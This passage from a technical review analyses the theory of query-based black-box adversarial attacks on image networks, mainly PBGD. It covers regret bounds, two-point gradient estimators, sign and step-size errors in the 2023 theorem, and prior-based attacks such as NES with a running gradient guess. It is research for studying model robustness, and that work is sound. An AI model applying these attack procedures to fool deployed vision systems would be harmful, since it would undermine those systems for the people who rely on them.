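Regret(T) ≤ D·G·√T

For example, with D = 10, G = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the step size is 0.05 and the regret is at most 2,000, or 0.2 per round. With 40,000 rounds, the regret bound doubles to 4,000, or 0.1 per round.

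### From exact gradients to two queries

The inequality for the sum holds for any vectors gₜ, including two-point estimates, so only its link to the regret changes. The attacker chooses δₜ before drawing the random direction, so the expected value of the estimate is the gradient of the smoothed function f̂ at δₜ. f̂ is convex because it is an average of shifted copies of a convex function, so the tangent argument applies to it. The length of a two-point estimate is at most NC, so the expected regret measured on f̂ is at most D·N·C·√T.

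Returning from f̂ to f adds a small cost. Smoothing a convex function never lowers it and raises it by at most Cγ. This means that f(δₜ) ≤ f̂(δₜ) and f̂(δ*) ≤ f(δ*) + Cγ, and so

Expected regret ≤ D·N·C·√T + C·γ·T

The first term doesn't contain γ, so if the loss values are exact, the attacker can choose γ small enough that the second term hardly matters. For instance, γ = 1/√T reduces the second term to C√T.

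The one-point estimate doesn't allow this. If the loss is never larger than B in absolute value, the estimate can be as long as NB/γ, and the bound becomes

D·N·B·√T/γ + C·γ·T

A small γ now makes the first term large. The bound is smallest at γ = √(DNB/C)/T^(1/4), where it equals 2√(DNBC)·T^(3/4). This is the rate of Flaxman and colleagues. The second query improves T^(3/4) to √T because it removes γ from the limit on the estimate's length.

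### The theorem for PBGD

Qu and colleagues assume that L is convex and Lipschitz with constant C, although an attacker who maximises L needs a concave one for this proof. They state the bound

Regret(T) ≤ N^(3/2)·C·√T

for a step size of α = √N/(2C√T) and a smoothing radius of γ = N^(3/2)/(6√T). The same bound applies to CR-PBGD, with the Lipschitz constant of the weighted loss.

The paper's definition of regret has the wrong sign for an attack. It subtracts the highest possible total loss from the total the attacker achieved, so the result is never positive and any positive upper bound holds automatically. The theorem is meaningful only if regret is the attacker's shortfall from that highest total, as above.

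The factor N^(3/2) comes from a lemma that they attribute to Zinkevich. For gradients no longer than G, the lemma gives a step size of √N/(2G√T) and a regret of at most √N·G·√T/2. This is the distance argument with D = √N/2, which is the distance from the centre of the cube of all possible images to one of its corners. Putting in the length limit G = NC gives a regret of N^(3/2)·C·√T/2 on the smoothed loss. Qu and colleagues allow another 3CγT for smoothing and choose γ to make the two parts equal. (One step on the way to 3CγT treats any two perturbations as if they were within γ of each other. This is wrong but harmless, since the correct cost is smaller.)

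The printed step size doesn't match this calculation. With G = NC, the lemma gives

α = √N/(2·NC·√T) = 1/(2√N·C·√T)

The printed step size, √N/(2C√T), has C where it should have NC, so it is N times too large. For a reduced Cityscapes image, N is 524,288. With steps this large, the term αTG²/2 dominates the distance argument, and the bound on the smoothed loss rises from N^(3/2)·C·√T/2 to about N^(5/2)·C·√T/4. The bound still grows as √T. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which used a fixed step size of 0.0005.

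The printed γ is consistent with the proof but far too large to use. For 15,000 rounds on a reduced Cityscapes image, it is about 517,000, but two images of that size can be at most 724 apart in the l2 norm, counting one value per pixel. The attacker can choose a smaller γ, which also improves the bound.

The lemma's D is also larger than necessary. The attack starts from the unaltered image, so under the default l2 budget δ* is at most 10 away, not 362. For the l-infinity norm, the theorem omits a factor because the distance argument uses l2 lengths while the limit NC applies to the l-infinity norm. A vector's l2 norm can be up to √N times its l-infinity norm. This omission is in addition to the sphere problem described earlier.

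### Expected regret and single runs

The theorem bounds the expected regret, an average over the attacker's random directions. In an appendix, Qu and colleagues call their bound "deterministic" and say that the attack reaches optimal performance "with probability 100%". They contrast it with "probabilistic" bounds from earlier work, which hold with probability 1 − p for a chosen p.

A bound on the expected regret doesn't limit the regret of every run. If nine runs have no regret and a tenth has a regret of 1,000, the average is 100. For a fixed loss, regret is never negative, so a bound on its expected value implies only that the probability of exceeding k times that bound is at most 1/k. Bounds that hold with high probability are generally stronger, and Lattimore prefers them because integrating them over p also bounds the expected regret.

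No useful bound can hold in every run of PBGD, because there is an extremely small chance that the attacker draws a direction almost perpendicular to the gradient in every round. On a linear loss, the perturbation would then barely improve on the unaltered image, and regret would grow in proportion to T.

An attacker who wants more certainty can repeat the attack. Each run has at least an even chance of staying within twice the expected regret, so the chance that ten independent runs all exceed that limit is less than one in 1,000. The attacker can average the perturbations within each run, query the model once with each average, and keep the best one. Lattimore describes a similar procedure for noisy feedback, where finding the best average takes more queries.

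With noisy feedback, a regret bound must be larger to hold with higher probability. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves this for one-variable problems with curvature everywhere. For every bandit algorithm, there is a problem on which the regret exceeds a level proportional to log(1/p) with probability at least p, for any p between about T^(−0.068) and 1/4. No such p exists until T reaches several hundred million, so the result doesn't cover runs as short as PBGD's. If the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, the part of the bound that depends on p grows only as √log(1/p).

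### Removing a factor of √N

Two-point estimates are usually much shorter than the limit NC, as the earlier calculation for a linear loss showed. Shamir (2015), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, proves that for every Lipschitz loss their average squared length grows at most in proportion to N, not N²:

E‖g‖² ≤ c·N·C²

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on N. The distance argument adds up squared lengths, so this average can replace (NC)². The expected regret is then at most D·C·√(cNT), plus the cost of smoothing.

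The proof uses the fact that in many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a Lipschitz function hardly varies over most of a sphere. On a sphere of radius γ, its values typically differ from their mean by at most about Cγ/√N. The losses at the two query points therefore differ by far less than the 2γC that the Lipschitz condition allows, and multiplying their difference by N/(2γ) gives a gradient estimate of length around C√N. The Poincaré inequality for the sphere, a standard limit on how much such functions vary, gives c = N/(N − 1), which is practically 1 for an image.

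The two query points must lie on opposite sides of δ. For example, suppose the loss is the length of δ and the attacker is at δ = 0, where this loss has a kink. The loss at γu is γ for every direction u, so an estimator that compares L(γu) with L(0) always has length N, while the symmetric estimator correctly returns zero. On smooth losses, the two estimators behave similarly.

Duchi, Jordan, Wainwright and Wibisono had already reached the √(NT) rate for smooth losses in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*. For losses with kinks, they needed a second layer of random smoothing and an extra logarithmic factor, which Shamir removed. Duchi et al. also proved a matching lower bound, so no method with two queries per round can improve on D·C·√(NT) by more than a constant factor in their setting. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses*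 (2026) still cites Shamir's guarantees as optimal for two-point feedback.

The difference is enormous at the size of an image. With an l2 budget of 10, an attacker who leaves the image unaltered falls short of the best perturbation by at most 10C per round. A bound on average regret is therefore informative only once it is below 10C. The next table shows when this happens for N = 524,288, with c taken as 1 and a negligible smoothing cost in the last two rows:

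| Bound | Average regret at most | Rounds until it is below 10C |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 theorem | N^(3/2)·C/√T | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| The same proof with D = 10 | 10·N·C/√T | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Shamir's length bound with D = 10 | 10·C·√(N/T) | 524,288 |

Even the last figure is far above PBGD's default of 15,000 rounds. These bounds are for the worst case, so the attack can still make progress in that many rounds, but no bound guarantees that it will.

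### One query per round

With one query per round, the smoothing proof gives a regret bound of order T^(3/4) and no better. Lattimore describes a 2016 result by Hu and co-authors that helps explain why. To reach √T, a proof would have to use some finer property of the gradient estimates than their bias and variance.

Other methods reached √T, at first with a huge dependence on N. Hazan and Li (2016) found an algorithm whose bound contains the factor 2^(N⁴). Bubeck, Eldan and Lee (2017) lowered the factor to N^10.5 with a polynomial-time algorithm, though Lattimore considers this algorithm nearly impossible to implement. For a reduced Cityscapes image, the 2017 bound would be lower than that of Flaxman and colleagues only after about N⁴⁰ rounds, a number with 229 digits.

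Fokkema and colleagues (2024) reached N^3.5 with a version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Lattimore (2026) reduced this to N^2.5 in the published edition of *Bandit Convex Optimisation*. Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (November 2026) then reached N^1.5, the rate Bubeck, Eldan and Lee had conjectured, in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*. Their bound holds with high probability, not just on average.

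Their algorithm samples one point per round from a Gaussian distribution and uses the single loss value to estimate both the slope and the curvature of a smoothed loss. It restarts whenever it can certify that it has done better than every point still under consideration. It stores an N by N matrix, which has 275 billion entries for a reduced Cityscapes image. A different proof technique may not improve the rate. Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, showed that the standard information-theoretic approach can't give a general bound better than N^1.5·√T.

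The best lower bound also improved in 2026. It had been N√T, which comes from linear losses, and *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) raised it to N^(4/3)·√T for runs of at least N^(10/3) rounds. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the proof under Rajaraman and Han's guidance. The proof uses a loss that roughly equals the larger of two parts. One part is a bowl whose lowest point the learner has to find. The other is low only inside a narrow tube in an unknown position, and it hides the bowl everywhere else. The learner must therefore use queries to locate the tube before it can observe the bowl's shape. Apart from logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of N^(1/6), which is about 9 for a reduced Cityscapes image.

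Rajaraman and Han also prove a lower bound of √N·T^(3/4) on worst-case regret for runs of N² to N^(10/3) rounds. The 2005 algorithm of Flaxman and colleagues is therefore optimal in that range, up to a constant. In shorter runs, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. For a reduced Cityscapes image, N² is 275 billion rounds, so no algorithm with noisy one-point feedback can have a useful worst-case guarantee for an attack of realistic length.

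These limits on one-point feedback depend on noise or on a loss that changes between rounds. If the model is fixed and returns exact scores, an attacker can get two-point feedback by querying δ + γu in one round and δ − γu in the next. The limits become relevant when a defender adds fresh noise to every answer.

### How tight the 2023 bound is

The table lists the main rates for convex losses, omitting logarithmic factors and treating the Lipschitz constant and the size of the budget as fixed. The entry for Agarwal and colleagues follows from their limit on the estimate's length, and the 2023 entry includes the √N from setting D = √N/2.

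| Result | Queries per round | Loss | Growth with T | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | 1 | Lipschitz, bounded | T^(3/4) | √N |
| Hazan and Li | 1 | bounded | √T | 2^(N⁴) |
| Bubeck, Eldan and Lee | 1 | bounded | √T | N^10.5 |
| Fokkema and colleagues | 1 | bounded | √T | N^3.5 |
| Bakhtiari and colleagues | 1 | bounded | √T | N^1.5 |
| Lower bound, Rajaraman and Han | 1, noisy | Lipschitz | √T for T ≥ N^(10/3) | N^(4/3) |
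| Agarwal and colleagues | 2 | Lipschitz | √T | N |
| *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* | 2 | smooth | √T | √N |
| Shamir | 2 | Lipschitz | √T | √N |
| Lower bound, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* | 2 | Lipschitz | √T | √N |
| Qu and colleagues | 2 | Lipschitz | √T | N^(3/2) |

Qu and colleagues call their bound "tight" and their rate optimal, which is true of the growth with T in the usual setting where the loss may vary from round to round, but not of the growth with N. With the same D in both bounds, theirs is larger than Shamir's by a factor of about √N, or 724 for a reduced Cityscapes image. With D = 10 in Shamir's bound, the factor is about 52,000. Shamir's estimator is the same as PBGD's for the l2 norm, so the weakness is in the analysis, not the attack.

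The √T lower bound for two-point feedback doesn't apply to an attack on a fixed model, because it comes from problems in which each round's loss is a new random sample. *Improved Dimension Dependence for Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Variations* (2026) gives a bound that depends on how much the gradients change between rounds. If the loss never changes, this bound is of order √(N³ log(NT)), which barely grows with T. The factor N³ makes it worse than Shamir's bound until T is well above N², so it doesn't help an attack on an image.

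### A faster rate for a label-only attack

Acceleration is another way to exploit a fixed objective. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proves a rate of 1/T² for a label-only attack on image classifiers. The attack minimises f(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest wrongly labelled point along the direction θ.

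Measuring f(θ) takes a binary search with many queries, but the attacker needs only one query to find out whether f is larger in a slightly different direction. The attacker moves a distance f(θ) in the new direction and checks the label. If the label is correct, the boundary in that direction is further away.

The basic attack, ARS-OPT, adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. Each round has three steps:

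1. Mix the current direction θ with a second direction m, which accumulates earlier updates, to get a lookahead direction.
2. At the lookahead direction, test q random perpendicular directions with one query each. Add them up with the signs found, and measure the slope along the sum.
3. Turn this slope into two gradient estimates of different lengths. Use the shorter one to update θ and the longer one, which is unbiased, to update m.

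PARS-OPT, the extended version, adds directions taken from the gradients of substitute models. Xu and colleagues prove that if f is smooth and convex, the expected gap between f(θ) and its minimum shrinks as 1/T² for an idealised version of the algorithm. The corresponding rate for a variant of Sign-OPT, an earlier label-only attack, is (ln T)/T. The practical algorithm replaces some exact quantities in the idealised version with estimates.

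The convexity assumption can't hold for this objective. Doubling θ doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't change f(θ). If a and b are two directions that aren't opposite, adding larger and larger multiples of b to a turns the direction towards b, so f approaches f(b). A convex function that approaches a finite limit this way can't have risen along the way, so f(b) is at most f(a). Swapping a and b shows that f(a) is also at most f(b). A continuous f can therefore be convex only if it is the same in every direction, which would leave nothing to optimise.

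The rate also leaves out the dimension N. For ARS-OPT with large q, the bound is proportional to (N/qT)², where qT is roughly the number of queries. Even with the most favourable settings, the theorem does not guarantee that the initial gap has halved until about πN queries. That is about 840,000 queries for colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, but the tests stopped at 20,000.

In those tests, on 1,000 ImageNet images, acceleration often but not always helped. Against a Swin Transformer classifier, the average l2 size of the perturbation after 10,000 queries was 9.90 for Sign-OPT and 7.21 for ARS-OPT. With the same two substitute models, it was 3.23 for PARS-OPT and 4.90 for Prior-OPT, which is unaccelerated. Against Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT (9.30 versus 8.79), but when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, it did better after 20,000 queries (12.69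 versus 16.28).

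## Whether the guarantee covers a real segmentation network

The theorem for PBGD doesn't cover an attack on a real segmentation network. Its proof assumes a concave loss, which ordinary networks don't have. Even with a concave loss, the bound would be far too large to be useful for the number of rounds an attacker can run. The 2023 paper doesn't include the calculations behind these two conclusions. Other results hold without a concave loss, but they guarantee much less than finding the best perturbation.

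### A bound that can't fail

As noted earlier, the regret in the theorem has the wrong sign, so the printed bound holds even for an attacker who submits the unaltered image in every round.

The slip probably comes from adapting Zinkevich's theorem, which is about a learner who minimises loss. Qu and colleagues keep its inequality but replace the lowest loss with the highest. Reversing the subtraction makes the regret a shortfall again, but their theorem is then false for the convex losses it assumes.

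### Climbing a convex loss

A convex loss never lies below its tangents. If g is the gradient at δₜ and δ* is the best perturbation, this means

L(δ*) − L(δₜ) ≥ g·(δ* − δₜ)

The left side of the inequality is the attacker's shortfall. The distance argument bounds the sum of the right side over all rounds, but this doesn't bound the shortfall, which can be larger than the right side. For a concave loss, the inequality is reversed and the proof works.

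A loss with one variable shows how much this matters:

L(δ) = max(0.1δ, −2δ − 1), for δ between −1 and 1

The graph is a lopsided V, steep on the left and nearly flat on the right. The loss is convex with a Lipschitz constant of 2, and its maximum is 1, at δ = −1. PBGD starts at 0, where the slope is 0.1, so it moves right and never turns back. (With one variable, u is either 1 or −1 and both give the same estimate, so chance plays no part.) The loss never exceeds 0.1, its value at δ = 1. The attacker therefore falls short by at least 0.9 in every round, while the theorem with its sign corrected would limit the total shortfall to 2√T:

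| Rounds T | Total shortfall, at least | Claimed limit, 2√T |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 100 | 90 | 20 |
| 15,000 | 13,500 | 245 |

The claim is false for every run of five or more rounds. A larger constant wouldn't fix this, because 0.9T eventually exceeds any multiple of √T.

An attacker who starts left of the kink, which is at about −0.48, does reach the maximum. Those starting points make up 26% of the range, so a few random restarts would solve this problem. Restarts help much less when there are many variables. If the loss is the sum of N such functions, one for each variable, a climb can end at any of the 2^N corners of the budget. A random start leads to the best corner with probability 0.26^N, which is about 2 in a trillion for 20 variables.

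### The shape of a network's loss

Many image networks are built from linear operations and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The space of images divides into regions within which no unit switches between zero and a positive value, so the logits are linear functions of the image in each region. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this fact to compute the curvature of such a network's loss exactly.

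Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so within a region each pixel's loss is convex in the perturbation, and so is the sum over pixels. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that a classifier's loss likewise curves upward or is flat at almost every input, but notes that these networks are still not convex overall. The kinks between regions can bend downward. For example, log(1 + exp(−|δ|)) curves upward on both sides of 0 but peaks at 0.

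The convexity assumption therefore roughly holds within a region but not across regions, whereas the proof needs the loss to be concave. Within a region, cross-entropy has strictly positive curvature along any direction that changes the model's probabilities. A ReLU network's loss can thus be concave over the whole budget, as the theorem requires, only if every perturbation in the budget gives the same probabilities, in which case the attack can't achieve anything.

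This argument fits PSPNet well, since the network consists of ReLUs and other linear or piecewise linear operations. It doesn't apply exactly to PSANet, whose attention layers multiply computed values together, but those layers don't make the loss concave.

An attacker could get closer to the theorem's conditions with a different loss. The logarithm of the ratio of two labels' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which is linear within a region. If the attacker fixes one wrong label per pixel and adds up these differences, the loss is both convex and concave within a region, so the corrected theorem holds there. But the images within an l2 budget of 10 almost certainly span many regions.

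The assumption that the loss is Lipschitz is much safer. Qu and colleagues support it with two studies of neural networks, and it holds for any ReLU network with cross-entropy because the network divides its input space into finitely many regions and the slope of the loss is bounded in each. They don't estimate the Lipschitz constant C, which could be very large.

### How large the bound is

Suppose the loss were concave after all. For an image of 1024 by 512 pixels and 15,000 rounds, the theorem would limit the average shortfall to

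N^(3/2)·C/√T ≈ 3.1 million × C

Any two perturbations within an l2 budget of 10 are at most 20 apart, so no shortfall can exceed 20C. The theorem's limit is 155,000 times larger. It takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ rounds to fall to 20C, which is twice the 10C threshold used earlier. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is roughly 230,000 years.

The limit is just as uninformative when expressed as a loss per pixel. Suppose a perturbation of length 10 can raise the average cross-entropy from 0.2 to 2. Then C is at least 94,000, and the theorem's bound on the average shortfall is at least 558,000 per pixel. By comparison, the smallest positive probability that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent gives a cross-entropy of about 103.

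The theorem's smoothing radius would also make the queries useless. In a 15,000-round attack, each query would change a typical pixel by about 700 times the full brightness range. Clipping the pixels to valid values would then turn both queries into random patterns of black and white with no trace of the original image.

Shamir's tighter bound, with its constant again taken as 1, falls below the largest possible shortfall, 20C, after about 131,000 rounds, or 393,000 if each pixel's three colour values are counted separately. At PBGD's default of 15,000 rounds, the bound is 59C, about three times the largest possible shortfall.

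A better analysis is unlikely to lower these numbers much. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) studies a fixed convex loss with exact values, which matches an undefended model better than the usual theory of noisy or changing losses. The best known methods for this setting need a number of queries proportional to the smaller of N/a² and N², where a is the required accuracy. The paper's lower bounds nearly match this, as its title indicates. N² is the smaller of the two only when a is below about 1/√N.

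### The case for assuming convexity

Qu and colleagues defend the convexity assumption by noting that earlier regret analyses also make it. They say researchers fall back on the convex case because optimising non-convex functions is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and because no tools exist for deriving the best solution. They add that convex analysis is often important in non-convex optimisation.

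The appeal to earlier work is flawed because those analyses assume convexity for a learner who minimises, which makes the problem easy, whereas the attacker maximises. Maximising a convex function is one of the hard problems that the assumption is supposed to avoid. For example, the maximum-cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. It amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, and it is NP-hard.

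Some tools do exist for non-convex losses. *Contextual Non-Convex Bandit Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Eldowa and Gaillard, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2008 for Lipschitz losses without assuming convexity. With N variables and one loss value per round, the bound grows as T^(1−1/(N+2)) over T rounds.

With two values per round, the bound improves to T^(1−1/N), or √T if N is 1 or 2. Eldowa, Rahier and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Leveraging Similarities in Multi-Armed Bandits* with a method that divides the whole range of actions into finer and finer cells and compares them by their differences in loss. This method would therefore find the maximum at −1 in the one-variable example above. PBGD fails there because it only moves uphill from its current point, not because the problem is too hard.

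These bounds are useless for an image, though. Halving the average shortfall under the T^(1−1/N) bound takes 2^N times as many rounds, a number with almost 158,000 digits when N is 524,288. Qu and colleagues are therefore right that no practical method can guarantee the best perturbation for an arbitrary loss in this many dimensions. Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, makes the same point about neural networks in general.

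Their last argument also has some merit. The smoothing identity, the symmetry between u and −u, and the limit on the estimate's length don't depend on convexity, and the non-convex theory uses all three. But that theory doesn't compare the attack with the best perturbation. It usually proves instead that the attack reaches a point where the loss has almost stopped rising.

### Stationary points of smooth losses

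A point is stationary if the loss has no slope there. Under a budget, the slope may still point outward, as long as the projection cancels the step. Researchers measure this with the gradient mapping, which is the distance a projected step actually moves, divided by the step size:

‖Proj(δ + αg) − δ‖ / α

In the earlier example L = δ₁² + 3δ₂, the best perturbation within an l2 budget of 1 is (0, 1). The gradient there is (0, 3), but the projection returns every step along it to (0, 1), so the gradient mapping is 0.

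For a smooth loss, a short calculation shows how long the search takes when the budget plays no role. With the best step size, a round of two-point ascent raises the loss by at least ‖a‖²/(2NH) on average, where a is the gradient and H limits how fast it changes. If the gradient were longer than s in every round, the loss would rise by at least s²/(2NH) per round. The loss can rise by at most some total Δ, so this can't continue for more than about

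2NHΔ/s²

rounds. With exact gradients the same argument gives 2HΔ/s², without the factor N. If exact gradients need 50 steps, the number in the white-box l2 tests of Qu and colleagues, two-point estimates need up to 26 million rounds for the same guarantee.

Nesterov and Spokoiny proved a result of this kind for exact loss values. *An Optimal Structured Zeroth-order Algorithm for Non-smooth Optimization* (2023) extends the analysis to several perpendicular directions per round. The largest step size its theorem allows is proportional to the number of directions divided by N, so using more directions reduces the number of rounds but not the total number of queries.

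When the loss values are noisy, the number of queries grows as N/s⁴ instead of N/s². Ghadimi and Lan's *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013) introduced a method for this case that returns a randomly chosen point from the run. The random choice matters because the proof bounds the average squared slope over all rounds, not the slope at the last point, which PBGD returns. In 2016, Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang extended the approach to constrained problems using the gradient mapping.

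### Stationary points of losses with kinks

ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, and their kinks make a small slope the wrong goal. For example, −|x| peaks at 0, but its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere else, so the slope doesn't shrink near the peak. Kornowski notes that even getting near a point with a small slope can, in the worst case, take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

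Current theory uses a weaker condition based on Goldstein's 1977 work. A point is Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within a distance ρ of it has length at most s. For example, the function −|x| has slopes of both 1 and −1 within ρ = 0.1 of x = 0.05. These slopes average to zero, so the point is Goldstein stationary.

*Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Lin, Zheng and Jordan, 2022) showed how to find such points from loss values alone, by climbing the smoothed loss as PBGD does. *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives the number of loss evaluations required as proportional to N^(3/2)/(ρs⁴).

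The factor N^(3/2) has two parts. The average squared length of a two-point estimate can be as much as NC², which contributes a factor of N. Smoothing over a ball of radius γ rounds off the kinks, but the gradient of the smoothed loss can still change at a rate of about C√N/γ. This rate replaces H and contributes the remaining √N.

Researchers had conjectured that N^(3/2) was the best possible dependence on N. Kornowski and Shamir (2023) disproved this in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*. Their method needs on the order of N/(ρs³) loss values, which is optimal in N and in both accuracy parameters.

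Neither result includes a budget. Liu and colleagues added one in 2024, again at a cost proportional to N^(3/2). Buzaglo and Kornowski (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, lowered it to N/(ρs³), so a budget no longer makes the problem harder. Of all these results, theirs comes closest to PBGD's setting, and they list adversarial attacks among the applications. With exact gradients and the signs reversed for an attacker, one stage of their method works as follows:

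1. Fix the current perturbation as an anchor.
2. Take M projected gradient steps without going further than r from the anchor. Measure each gradient at a random point on the line from the anchor to the current position.
3. Choose one of the M positions at random as the next anchor.

Using a random point on the line removes the need for convexity. For any differentiable loss, the average slope along a line multiplied by the line's length equals the rise in loss from one end to the other, so low regret on the measured gradients means that the loss actually rises. If the area around the anchor isn't stationary, a stage gains about r·s, so there can be at most about Δ/(rs) such stages. Each stage needs about (G/s)² steps, where G bounds the length of the gradients, so the total is about ΔG²/(rs³). Using two-point estimates in place of gradients raises G² from C² to about NC², which accounts for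 the factor N.

The next table compares these rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Result | Loss | Budget | Loss values needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov and Spokoiny | smooth, exact values | no | N/s² |
| Ghadimi and Lan | smooth, noisy values | no | N/s⁴ |
| Lin, Zheng and Jordan | Lipschitz | no | N^(3/2)/(ρs⁴) |
| Kornowski and Shamir | Lipschitz | no | N/(ρs³) |
| Buzaglo and Kornowski | Lipschitz | yes | N/(ρs³) |

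For a reduced Cityscapes image with an l2 budget of 10, the last rate gives 10,000N, or about 5 billion loss values, with ρ = 1, s = C/10, Δ = 10C and all constants set to 1. A default PBGD run uses 30,000 queries. The constants in the proof for exact gradients would multiply the 5 billion by more than two million. Kornowski proved that even a method with exact gradients needs on the order of 1/(ρs³) gradients in the worst case, so a white-box attacker avoids only the factor N.

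These theorems show what a modified version of PBGD could guarantee, but they don't cover PBGD as published. The published version uses a fixed step size of 0.0005 that isn't matched to the loss, and it returns the last perturbation instead of one chosen at random.

### Why a stationary point can be a weak attack

In the one-variable example, PBGD ends at δ = 1, where the slope points outward and the projection cancels every step. This point is stationary, but its loss is a tenth of the maximum, and a stationarity guarantee does not bound that gap.

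A stationary point need not be a peak of the loss. It can also be the bottom of a valley or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. This problem is worse for ReLU networks with cross-entropy, because their loss is convex within each linear region. If the gradient is exactly zero at a point inside both a region and the budget, that point must be a lowest point of the region. The stationary points that help an attacker therefore lie on the kinks between regions or at the edge of the budget.

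Guarantees that rule out valleys and saddles also use the curvature of the loss. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) notes that most methods based on function values lack such guarantees when the loss isn't convex. Earlier methods that had them required the loss to have continuous second derivatives. The new method relaxes this requirement but still needs a Lipschitz gradient, which a ReLU network's loss doesn't have.

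The unaltered image may be close to stationary. If there are two labels and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.999 at every pixel, each pixel contributes only about a thousandth as much to the gradient as a confidently mislabelled one would. The slope at δ = 0 could then easily be below C/10, because C is set by the steepest slope anywhere. In that case, an attack that never changed the image would meet the condition used in the calculation above. Real images usually contain some uncertain pixels, such as those along the edges of objects, which give the attacker a slope to start from.

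The attack may still be effective even though its guarantee is weak. White-box PGD also has no guarantee of finding the best perturbation, because the loss is non-concave, yet it sharply lowered pixel accuracy in the white-box tests. Experiments are needed to determine whether PBGD can do something similar with its much noisier gradient estimates.

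## Searching fewer dimensions

The number of queries needed for a good gradient estimate grows with the dimension N. An attacker needs fewer queries if they search only a small set of perturbations, such as those on a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the image, or if they keep all N values but start from a good guess at the gradient. Both methods require a prior, which is some knowledge of the gradient before the first query.

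### How much of the gradient a small space must hold

Suppose the attacker draws random directions only from a space with d dimensions. The estimate can then capture only the part of the gradient that lies in that space. Let A be the length of that part divided by the length of the whole gradient. A theorem by Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, implies that with k directions the typical cosine between the estimate and the gradient is

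A · √(k/(d + k − 1))

This is the earlier cosine formula with d in place of N, multiplied by A. With few directions, the smaller space helps only if A² is greater than d/N. A randomly chosen space has an A² of d/N on average, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one at random.

Images offer such spaces because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) averaged the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images over square tiles. The cosine between the averaged and original gradients, which is exactly A, stayed fairly high even for large tiles. Their attack uses 6-by-6-pixel tiles, which reduces the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image to about 7,500. At that size, tiling helps if A is above about 1/6.

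### A running guess at the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the gradient changes slowly during an NES attack. Gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet NES estimates each one from scratch.

They argue that NES is close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient, because its estimate nearly matches the least-squares estimate, which is the shortest vector that fits all the measured slopes. Their proof bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, the bound is 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed the squared length. A better reason to expect the estimates to agree is that random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

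Their own attack keeps a running guess v and corrects it with two queries per round. In outline, a round works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u with a length of about 1.
2. Query the model at δ + γ(v + ηu) and δ + γ(v − ηu), where η sets how far the two trial guesses are from v.
3. Divide the first loss minus the second by γη, multiply by u and by a step size, and add the result to v.
4. Move the image a fixed distance along v and project it onto the budget.

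The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would push v away from the gradient. With tiles, the attacker defines v and u on the coarse grid and enlarges them before each query.

For a linear loss, v is a running sum of two-point estimates. For l-infinity budgets, the attack uses a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. This is equivalent to applying the hyperbolic tangent to each entry of the same running sum. Because the hyperbolic tangent preserves signs and the image step uses only the signs of v, it affects where the attacker queries but not how a given sum moves the image.

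The tests used 10,000 ImageNet images, the Inception-v3 classifier and at most 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Failures, l-infinity | Failures, l2 | Average queries, l-infinity | Average queries, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Running guess | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,781 | 2,690 |
| Running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 1,117 | 1,858 |

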